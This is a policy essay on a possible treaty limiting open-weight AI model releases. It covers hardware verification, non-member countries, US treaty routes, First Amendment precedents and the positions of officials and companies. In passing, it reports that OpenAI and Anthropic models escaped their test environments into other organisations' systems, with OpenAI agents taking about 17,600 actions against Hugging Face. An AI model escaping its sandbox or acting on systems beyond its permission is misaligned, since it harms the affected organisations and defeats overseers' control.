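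Little of this verification technology is ready. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that chips able to report on their own use, and to resist tampering by a capable state, would need another two to five years of development, though less secure versions might take only months. They knew of no significant progress in the previous year or so, and thought inspectors would have to be on site until the technology matured. In May 2026 MIRI still put early research on verification in the first stage of its path to a treaty. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that governments should shift their attention to hardware anyway, because weights spread like encryption software, while chips, like centrifuges, are physical objects that can be inspected. That is right for controlling who can train a model, but it does much less to control a model that someone has already trained, since an employee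 could still upload the weights from a perfectly monitored data centre.

### A country that stays outside and publishes

A single publisher in a country outside a treaty on open weights can supply every user in the world, including those in countries that have kept the rules. Nuclear proliferation is different, because a country that stays outside the treaty may acquire a bomb but doesn't give one to everybody else.

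China's participation matters most, because its companies publish the best open models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped training, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A release limit that bound only American companies would not gain even that much time. Just Security objects to shutting down American open-weight development on the grounds that this would probably not slow China. The objection is correct, so a treaty without China would be close to worthless.

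Scher and colleagues expect that if China joined, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. That delay would be useful for repairing software, but it would be temporary, so the treaty would need some way to deal with other countries.

These proposals rely mainly on restricting access to chips. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation, and Scher and colleagues would normally refuse sales to non-members. This could work well against a country that has to import its chips, but it is much weaker against China, which makes some of its own. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind the United States because of its shortage of computing power, yet the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights.

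Harsher measures don't suit the problem well. Sanctions might deter a government that cares about trade. Military strikes, which the MIRI draft allows against a non-member building superintelligence, could stop a training run but not the spread of a file already copied to many computers, and no sensible government would use them for that. Blocking foreign models at home is possible, but it would push some users towards obscure sites where nobody checks the files. It would also deprive American defenders of tools that attackers would still have, a concern Microsoft (2026) raises in a letter opposing a ban on open weights.

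Much therefore depends on the treaty's terms for taking effect and for withdrawal. Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so the United States and New Zealand could bind themselves while China kept publishing weights. An American negotiator would want the treaty to start only once both the United States and China had ratified. A country leaving a release treaty would have nothing to rebuild and could publish its best models on the day its notice ran out, so the other members would want the right to leave at the same moment.

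Negotiators could also let members publish any model no more dangerous than one a non-member had already released. This would spare American companies a restriction that no longer protected anyone. But a single determined publisher outside the treaty could gradually remove the limit by releasing increasingly dangerous models, which members could then match.

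## Treaty power and free speech: the legal routes to a binding commitment

A president who wanted the United States to join a release treaty would first have to choose a legal form for the agreement. International law treats all binding agreements alike, but American law recognises several kinds, which need different votes and differ in how easy they are to leave. Whichever kind the president chose, stopping American companies from publishing weights would almost certainly also take an act of Congress, and that act would have to survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

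### Four forms of commitment

Americans usually take "treaty" to mean an Article II treaty. The president's officials negotiate and sign it, and two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress, that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

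More than 90 percent of the country's binding agreements are executive agreements, which skip the Senate vote that treaties require. Congress can approve one by passing an ordinary statute, before or after the negotiations, as it did with the North American trade pact NAFTA. A sole executive agreement, like the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests only on the president's own constitutional powers. A president can also base an agreement on an earlier treaty. No AI treaty is available for this, though a president might claim that a limit on models that help people make pathogens carries out the Biological Weapons Convention. Senators would probably object that the Senate did not consent to such a limit when it approved the convention.

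| Form | Votes in Congress | What it can oblige private persons to do | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present; a publication ban also needs a statute | Little by itself; with a statute, anything the Constitution allows | Probably alone, after any notice period in the treaty |
| Agreement approved by statute | A majority of both houses, and in practice 60 senators | Whatever the statute requires, within the Constitution | Probably alone, unless the statute restricts it |
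| Sole executive agreement | None | Almost nothing beyond what existing statutes already allow | Alone, after any notice period |
| Political commitment | None | Nothing | Alone, at any time, without breaking international law |

No court has decided which agreements a president must submit to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court called this a political question and declined to rule on it. The State Department considers factors including how far an agreement commits the whole nation, whether it affects state laws, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers. These factors are strong enough reason for a president to seek some form of congressional approval for a limit on publishing weights, but they don't clearly favour a treaty over a statute.

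Senators would have a better claim to a treaty vote if they saw the limit as arms control. When approving several arms treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. But a 1961 law allows approval by either treaty or statute, and in 1972 Congress used a statute to approve a five-year interim agreement with the Soviet Union limiting strategic weapons. A limit on publishing weights may not count as arms control, because the armed forces could keep using every model they have.

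A sole executive agreement is the fastest binding route, but a president cannot create a new domestic offence through a deal with China. The president could work around this by using powers Congress has already granted. For example, the Commerce Department could narrow its export exclusion for published technology, and the president could promise China to keep it narrow. Some scholars think the president has enough authority to make such an agreement when existing law is sufficient to implement it and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration defended an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on those grounds. Critics reply that the Constitution, a treaty or a statute must authorise the agreement itself.

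Companies would also challenge the new regulation. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One difficulty is that the Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to settle a question of great economic and political importance. Congress passed the main export control statute in 2018, long before anyone had published a model that could write working attack code.

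Political commitments need no vote in Congress, but since September 2023 the State Department has had to report to Congress each month on those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The agreement with China on the Super Intelligence Dialogue would probably have to be reported. Arrangements made under military or intelligence authority are exempt, so a president could keep a warning channel run by the intelligence agencies out of these reports.

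### The votes in the new Senate

Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 with a net gain of four seats. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), written while votes were still being counted, reported that they would hold at least 51 of the 100 seats. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 attend, so 34 can block it. If only 90 attend, 60 can approve it and 31 can block it.

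This Senate sits from January 2027 to January 2029, when Trump's term also ends. Only a president can ratify a treaty, so these senators matter mainly for a treaty that Trump supports. He would need 18 Democrats if all 49 Republicans followed him, and 34 if 16 Republicans refused. Seventeen senators from each party could block the treaty, even if the two groups had different reasons.

An agreement approved by statute needs a majority in both houses. If everyone votes, that is 218 votes in the House of Representatives and 51 in the Senate, or 50 with the vice president breaking a tie. But senators can filibuster the bill, and ending debate takes 60 votes even if some senators are absent, because the rule counts all sitting senators. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need nine Republicans.

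The statute therefore needs only seven fewer votes than a treaty in a full Senate, but it also needs a House majority. For an agreement that requires no new domestic law, the choice is fairly close. For a ban on publication, the statute is clearly easier because Congress can approve the agreement and forbid publication in a single bill. Supporters of an Article II treaty would need 67 senators to consent to it, and then 60 senators and a House majority to pass the law that enforces it.

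A Senate majority could also weaken or abolish the filibuster, whereas changing the two-thirds rule for treaties would take a constitutional amendment. Congress has sometimes promised to vote quickly on trade agreements, with limited debate and no amendments. It could do the same for AI agreements, although the law making that promise would probably itself need 60 Senate votes.

Congress cannot use any of these routes without the president. Two thirds of each house could pass a domestic ban on publication over a veto, but they could not negotiate with China or ratify an agreement.

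### From a treaty to a law that binds companies

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts do not enforce every treaty provision directly. Medellín v. Texas (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death without telling him he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider such cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But because Congress had not made the ruling domestic law and the president could not do so by memorandum, the Court held that Texas courts did not have to apply it, and Texas executed Medellín later that year.

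If a treaty with China and other countries required each member to ban the publication of certain models, the United States would be bound by that duty once the treaty took effect. But prosecutors could not charge an American company for publishing such a model until Congress passed a law against it. Some lower courts have suggested that no treaty can create criminal penalties by itself, whatever its wording, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on that directly. A careful president would get the statute passed before ratifying, because without it the United States could be in breach of the treaty even though its companies had broken no law.

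A treaty can also widen what Congress may do. In Missouri v. Holland (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting birds that migrated between the United States and Canada. Before there was a treaty, two lower courts had struck down similar laws because they thought the states, not Congress, controlled wildlife within their borders. Supporters of a release limit probably don't need this extra power, because Congress can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a company that posts a model for the whole world to download is engaged in both.

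Bond v. United States (2014) bears more on how Congress should draft the law. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court did not overrule Holland, although two justices wanted to abandon its reasoning. It held that the statute did not cover Bond's crime because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over local policing.

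Publishing a model worldwide is hardly a local crime, so a court would have less reason to read a statute on weights so narrowly. But a vague ban on releasing "dangerous models" could be hard to enforce against a student who uploaded a modified model. Congress would do better to name the capabilities that concern it and state whether the law covers individuals.

### How a later president could leave

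Presidents have ended treaties without asking Congress for most of the past century. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in Goldwater v. Carter (1979) without deciding who was right. George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led to another lawsuit, which a district court dismissed as a political question that courts cannot resolve, as Lawfare recounts.

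The issue came back on 7 January 2026, when the Trump administration announced that it was leaving more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Just Security gives the mainstream view that a president may leave such a treaty if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute sets limits. Opponents may never get a ruling on this, because legal scholars expect them to struggle to show standing to sue, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

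Congress can try to limit a president's power to withdraw from a treaty in advance. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The Justice Department had argued in 2020 that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal at all. It objected to a law that required only 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory. No court has decided whether such restrictions are valid.

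It is also unsettled whether a later president could rejoin a treaty under the Senate's original vote, a question raised in Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026). If not, one president could quickly withdraw from a treaty on open weights, and the next would need 67 Senate votes to rejoin.

Agreements that a president joins alone are even more fragile. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, an expert named Victor says that presidents who join such agreements "can also unjoin them". The first departure took almost four years because of the agreement's waiting periods. A long notice period may therefore protect a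 treaty on open weights better than the treaty's legal form does.

If the United States left a treaty, the statute that carried it out would remain in force unless Congress had made it lapse with the treaty. Publication would stay illegal until Congress changed the law, although a president who opposed the statute could stop enforcing it. China would therefore have good reason to want the limit in a statute. But Congress could also make publication legal again while the treaty still bound the United States under international law, because American courts apply whichever is later when a statute and a treaty conflict.

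### Why a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England. An agreement with Britain let an American military court try her, and it convicted her without the jury a civilian court would have provided. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try her. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits.

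A majority applied that principle to speech in Boos v. Barry (1988). Washington, D.C. had banned signs near an embassy that brought the foreign government into disrepute. Defenders of the ban cited the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity, but the Court struck down the ban. Likewise, if a limit on releasing model weights violated the First Amendment, a promise to China would not make it constitutional.

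The Senate has sometimes consented to a treaty on the condition that nothing in it requires action the Constitution prohibits. With such a condition, a court could strike down the American limit without putting the United States in breach. But China would then be relying on a limit that an American court could strike down, while the Chinese government faces no comparable risk from its own courts. Negotiators could let the other members suspend their own limits if that happened.

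### The fight over encryption exports

The closest precedents come from a dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

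Under the export rules, an engineer named Philip Karn could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but the State Department would not let him export the same programs on a disk. Readers abroad could have typed the programs in from the book, so the restriction was mostly an inconvenience to them.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. After officials told him he needed a licence, he sued in 1995. A federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one, in 1999. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide adequate court review. The majority limited its ruling to source code and did not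 hold that all software is speech.

Bernstein v. Department of Justice is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before any rehearing took place. The better precedent is Junger v. Daley (2000), in which Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

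EFF, the digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, now applies the principle that "code is speech" to AI. It argues that export controls on language models deprive people of tools they need for free expression without making anyone safer. The principle is sound for source code, but neither case gives people a right to publish software regardless of what it does.

The compromise of 2000 may be more useful than the rulings. It let people publish encryption source code without a licence if, by the time they published, they told the government where to find the code or sent it a copy. The government later dropped this requirement for most published encryption code. The compromise is an American precedent for requiring notice of publication, though a treaty on weights would need notice some weeks before publication. No court decided whether the encryption requirement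 was constitutional.

### Are published weights speech?

The argument for protecting weights as speech is based on a comparison with source code. Like code, weights are information that makes a computer do something, and researchers learn from them. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a comment to the Commerce Department, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the browser developer Mozilla, warning that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In the same article, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed because he regards weights as instructions to a machine, not as something people use to communicate with each other.

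Rozenshtein's argument about code is the stronger one. A programmer can read a page of Bernstein's program and learn how he solved a problem, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, because they are billions of numbers. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and the Bernstein panel did not rule on object code. Researchers can still study weights with the right tools, as they can a large set of measurements, but that is a better reason to give researchers access to a dangerous model than to publish it.

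Another argument is based on models' outputs. One article in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech", which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on people's right to receive information and on developers' editorial control over their models' answers. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) is more cautious and defends protection for many chatbot outputs.

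Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech because nobody is communicating when the model produces text. He accepts that courts should give some review to rules on tools that help people speak, but less strictly than they review rules on speech itself. But the First Amendment also protects readers, and a reader can gain as much from a model's explanation of tax law as from a person's.

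The editorial argument fits closed models much better than open ones. A company that runs a chatbot continually decides what the chatbot will answer, somewhat as an editor does, but if the company publishes the weights, anyone can change those answers. The right to receive information is a better argument for open weights, because a release limit would prevent Americans from running certain models themselves. That argument is weaker if they can ask a closed service the same lawful questions.

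Courts have barely begun to address these questions. According to Lyons, the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is. The parties settled before the court reached a final answer. A ruling would not have decided whether model weights are speech, because the case concerned a chatbot's output.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats the free-speech question as one about the functional and expressive sides of weights. Courts could avoid choosing between the two. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hackers' magazine had posted online a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A federal appeals court treated the program as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A similar ruling on weights seems more likely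 to me than full protection or none.

### How closely a court would examine a limit

The outcome would depend heavily on how a court classified the limit.

| If the court saw the limit as | The government would have to show |
|---|---|
| A rule about a product, with no speech involved | A rational reason for it |
| A rule about what software does, whatever ideas it carries | An important interest, and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
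| A rule about what a model tells people | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it (strict scrutiny) |
| A licence that officials could refuse before publication | Enough to overcome a heavy presumption against prior restraints, with strict procedural safeguards |

The Supreme Court took the second approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment issue, and found that protecting Americans' data from China justified the law. The justices warned against reading the decision broadly, but it suggests that they will accept a serious burden on a technology people use to speak if the government's reason is unrelated to what those people say.

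That makes a limit on hacking ability easier to defend than one on help with biological weapons. A rule against publishing a model that can break into networks targets what the model does and need not refer to any message. But a model that explains how to grow a pathogen gives information to a human reader, so a court might treat a rule against publishing it as one about content. A Lawfare article on California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that could easily produce instructions for a biological weapon, calls the First Amendment objections "quite weak". That may be too confident for a treaty's ban on publication, but preventing mass death is about as compelling an interest as a government can have. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court even let the government ban advice to terrorist groups about peaceful activities.

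The bigger obstacle is the law on prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance. American courts generally prefer to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they broke the law, but with weights that punishment comes too late. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

In 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, mainly because the harm from wrongly allowing publication could be irreversible. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. The case supports limiting the release of dangerous model weights, but it also shows how quickly a restraint becomes pointless when someone else publishes.

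A reciprocal treaty could considerably strengthen the government's legal case for a ban on publishing open weights, though it cannot override the First Amendment. Judges ask whether a restriction on speech prevents the harm it targets. An American ban would silence American publishers for very little benefit if Chinese companies kept publishing equally capable models. If China accepted the same limit, the government could show that the ban worked.

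### The design with the best chance

Vagle's idea of building First Amendment protections into any licensing system is sensible. They would give the system a chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech, and would make the procedure fairer for developers even if it decides they are not.

Older cases show what those protections might be. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned a state board that censored films, the Supreme Court set out three requirements for licensing speech:

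1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and can hold up the film only briefly before a court rules.
2. The censor, not the film's distributor, must go to court to stop it, and must prove that the law allows this.
3. The court must decide promptly.

In a 1971 case about obscene photographs seized at the border, the Court allowed officials 14 days to start proceedings and 60 days for a decision. Under similar rules for weights, a developer would submit a model, the government would test it, and the developer could publish it unless officials asked a judge to block publication before a deadline. A month of testing might be defensible. A study of whether novices could make a pathogen with the model's help would probably take longer, and officials would need a judge's permission to delay publication until the study ended.

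The Court has relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on content, such as permits for large events in a park. A limit based purely on a model's hacking ability might qualify, but Congress would be unwise to count on it, because no court has decided whether a capability threshold for AI models is content-neutral.

A law that requires a delay and testing before a model's weights are released, and lets a court extend the delay for a few dangerous models, would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Congress should write the limit itself, record its evidence of the danger and define narrowly which abilities the limit covers. Developers should remain free to publish their research, sell access to the model and let vetted researchers examine it. The statute should also exempt any model that adds little to what people can already download. Each of these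 choices would reduce the speech the law restricts, and most would also make it better policy.

A flat ban above a compute threshold would be harder to defend because it would catch large models that pose no particular danger, and a judge would ask why the government had not tested them instead. The ban would, however, give officials no discretion, and because it applied to everyone, it might not count as a prior restraint in the technical sense. A system that let officials refuse permission for vague national security reasons would repeat the faults that the Bernstein panel found in the encryption rules.

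Even a duty to give notice carries some legal risk, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can make people disclose. That risk is lower for a confidential technical report than for a public statement on a disputed subject.

Foreign control over the decision would make the legal problem much worse. If a treaty gave a foreign government a veto over publication, like the one the MIRI draft gives a Chinese inspector over large American training runs, that government could stop an American company from publishing something that no American official or judge considered dangerous. A treaty could let Chinese testers submit evidence, but an American authority would have to make the decision, and an American court would need the power to overturn it.

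Congress would face a separate legal challenge if it tried to keep Chinese weights out of the country. Foreign companies have no First Amendment rights when they publish abroad, but Americans have a right to receive what those companies publish. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The TikTok decision gives the government more room than it had in 1965, though no court has applied either case to model weights. The government would be in a stronger legal position if China itself stopped the release, because an American court would have no American restriction to review.

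## Who in Washington and in industry supports or opposes international limits

A treaty on open weights would need a willing president, votes from both parties in the Senate and, in practice, some support from the companies it restricted. Many influential people in Washington and the AI industry now want international rules on AI, but far fewer have asked for limits on open weights, and some oppose them. In a September 2026 speech to the UN Security Council, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for both mandatory disclosure rules and more open models.

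### Inside the administration

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House technology office, is the administration's most consistent opponent of international rules. He told the Security Council on 23 September that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In the same speech, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He therefore accepted that governments would talk about AI, but did not want the talks to lead to international rules. He is no more supportive of limits on open weights, since in New Delhi he offered other countries open models as an alternative to global governance.

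At the State Department, Jacob Helberg distrusts supranational bodies but has left room for coordination on cyber threats. He is generally wary of regulation, and said in Brussels in April 2026 that the EU's rules were driving American companies away, according to Nextgov. The State Department has the most experience negotiating treaties, but the Treasury leads the talks with China, the one country a treaty on open weights could not work without.

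Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most open of the four to agreements with China. He proposed the incident channel and wants to compare how the two countries test models before release. But he has not endorsed a limit on open weights, and his answer to dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead of them.

The Commerce Department's actions matter more than its officials' statements about treaties. Its testing centre, CAISI, has measured the hacking skills of Chinese open models, and its export officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models in June. The department therefore has much of the evidence for a release limit and the closest existing legal power to impose one, although its export rules still exempt published weights. If a future president wanted a treaty, Commerce would probably do much of the work of applying it.

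Trump can overrule all of them. According to Roytburg, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) on the morning of his September summit with Xi. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law. The threat of prosecution may deter a company that sells access to a closed model, but it does little about an open one, because the weights can't be recalled after a conviction.

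### Congress before and after the elections

The bill in Congress that bears most directly on open weights is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as releasing a model or giving others access to it outside the developer's custody, which is broad enough to cover publishing its weights. It is a domestic bill and mentions no treaty partner, but a treaty that required testing would need a law much like it.

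Other bills treat open models mainly as a problem of Chinese influence. In January 2025 Hawley alone proposed banning the import of AI technology from China, which critics said could make it a crime to download DeepSeek. That June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Its lead sponsors were John Moolenaar (R) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) in the House and Rick Scott (R) and Gary Peters (D) in the Senate. Support for these bills is poor evidence of support for a treaty, because a senator can want Chinese weights kept out of federal agencies and still want American companies to publish as many of their own as possible.

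Views on slowing AI down only partly follow party lines. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, and Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium on AI in September 2026. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so nearly every Republican senator was unwilling to exempt the industry from state rules on those terms. Some of these senators wanted to protect children or musicians and had no interest in dangerous capabilities.

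Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections, so from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. Ted Cruz, a Republican who favours light regulation, will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. A testing bill is now more likely to reach the floor. The chances of a treaty have improved less, because it still needs many Republican votes and a president who will ratify it.

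Democrats in power would not necessarily support a limit on open weights. When California's legislature considered SB 1047 in 2024, Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, some of them partly because they feared it would hurt open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

Both sides of the industry have also spent heavily on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch the political group Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side. The dispute was mostly over domestic law, and candidates whom either group helped elect have not necessarily taken a position on treaties.

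### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. In Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot says he was responding to the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. He called the session the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the session was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

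Yoshua Bengio spoke first and asked for the most. He called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition gives them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Licensing would lead more directly to a limit on open weights than the other proposals that day, because a licensing authority can also decide whether a developer may publish its model.

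The first step in Dario Amodei's plan is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the second is mutual verification. The third combines an alert system with common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua.

The ban is a sensible start because almost no government would defend the practice, but for the same reason it would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI, and a terrorist who downloads a model to make one is already breaking the law. A limit on weights works earlier, by keeping the model from the terrorist. Amodei's other two steps are more useful for setting such a limit, since governments would need common tests and a way to check each other before they could agree on which models must stay unpublished.

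Amodei has gone further on domestic policy. In June 2026 he argued for mandatory third-party testing and said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so this power would let the government limit open-weight releases if it applied to open developers too. Anthropic's position has hardened since the Paris summit of February 2025, when it welcomed voluntary safety plans from more than 16 companies.

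Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for assessing AI capabilities and risks, a rapid system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share new vulnerabilities. He also said no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Of his proposals, incident reporting comes closest to what Washington and Beijing have accepted. It would place a duty on OpenAI, whose own agents had caused the best-known incident of the summer.

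In a Financial Times article in July 2026, Altman had already proposed a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Two days before the Council met, OpenAI published proposals for international safety standards (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, 2026). It wanted the United States to lead the work on them (Reuters, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026).

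American leadership makes Altman's proposed forum easier for the administration to accept than a UN body, though it would still be a new oversight body of the kind Washington asked the G20 not to create. Open weights would also weaken the forum, because its main reward for following the rules would be access to advanced models, and a government that can download a nearly equal model from Hugging Face has less reason to follow them. Altman's plan would work better with some limit on publishing the most capable weights, whether or not he wants one.

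### Delangue's defence of open models

Delangue spoke last, by video. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, in The Next Web's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). He meant that attackers might have better AI than defenders, and that a few companies or countries might have better AI than everyone else. In July, OpenAI's agents had carried out about 17,600 actions against his company's systems. His team used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after closed models refused to help.

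He did not oppose international rules in general. He wanted stronger global standards for monitoring AI and disclosing incidents, including a duty to share full agent traces, the records of everything an agent did. That duty would fall mostly on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see what their agents do, and a criminal running an open model on rented computers will not comply with it.

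His story is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models that don't refuse, but it is less relevant to a limit at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best American models, and Hugging Face could still have used it under a treaty that exempted weights people could already download. But an older open model might not be enough against a later attack by much stronger agents. Closed developers could give vetted security teams versions of their models with fewer refusals, but a hospital or a small company would have to arrange that before the attack, and many would not.

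China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should promote open-source models, and warned against forming a clique that forced others to take sides. An American president who proposed a limit on open weights would be asking China to restrict something it had just recommended. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the company heads more support, agreeing that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards.

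### Meta and Nvidia

Gold writes that the White House and its allies are "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That fairly describes the mood at the UN, but it is less true of American industry. Roytburg notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei and Altman in an NBC News interview the same week.

Zuckerberg's view of open weights has changed. In 2024 he wrote that open source was the path forward for AI, and that closing American models would not keep them from China because Chinese spies could steal them anyway. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He now seems to want Meta to keep that choice, even though it may choose to keep its models closed. A treaty would take away that choice for the most capable models.

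Nvidia has the largest commercial interest in open models of any American company. It sells chips to those who run them, and cheap models bring it more customers. Customers often reach closed models through a few large companies, some of which now design their own chips. Nvidia also publishes open models and has bought Hugging Face, according to *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) from GoodTech, a French site that supports open source. A treaty that required hosting sites to check models before offering them would therefore apply to a company Nvidia owns.

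The positions are easier to compare side by side.

| Actor | International rules in general | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House technology office | Against "global governance" (September 2026) | Promotes open models abroad (February 2026) |
| State Department | Sceptical of supranational bodies, open to coordination on real-world harms (June 2026) | Not among the subjects Helberg listed |
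| Treasury | For an incident channel and comparing tests with China (September and November 2026) | Relies on the American lead instead (November 2026) |
| Commerce Department | Tests models jointly with Britain (July 2026) | Exempts published weights from export controls |
| Anthropic | For agreements in steps, with verification (September 2026) | Wants government power to block deployment, which could cover release (June 2026) |
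| OpenAI | For a US-led forum and incident reporting (July and September 2026) | Has published open weights itself (August 2025) |
| Hugging Face | For mandatory disclosure of incidents (September 2026) | Against concentrating AI in a few companies (September 2026) |
| Nvidia | Its July 2026 letter is about open weights | Defends open release (July 2026) |
| Meta | Zuckerberg dissented from Amodei and Altman (September 2026) | Wants to decide for itself what to publish (July 2025) |

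### Do closed developers want to ban their competitors?

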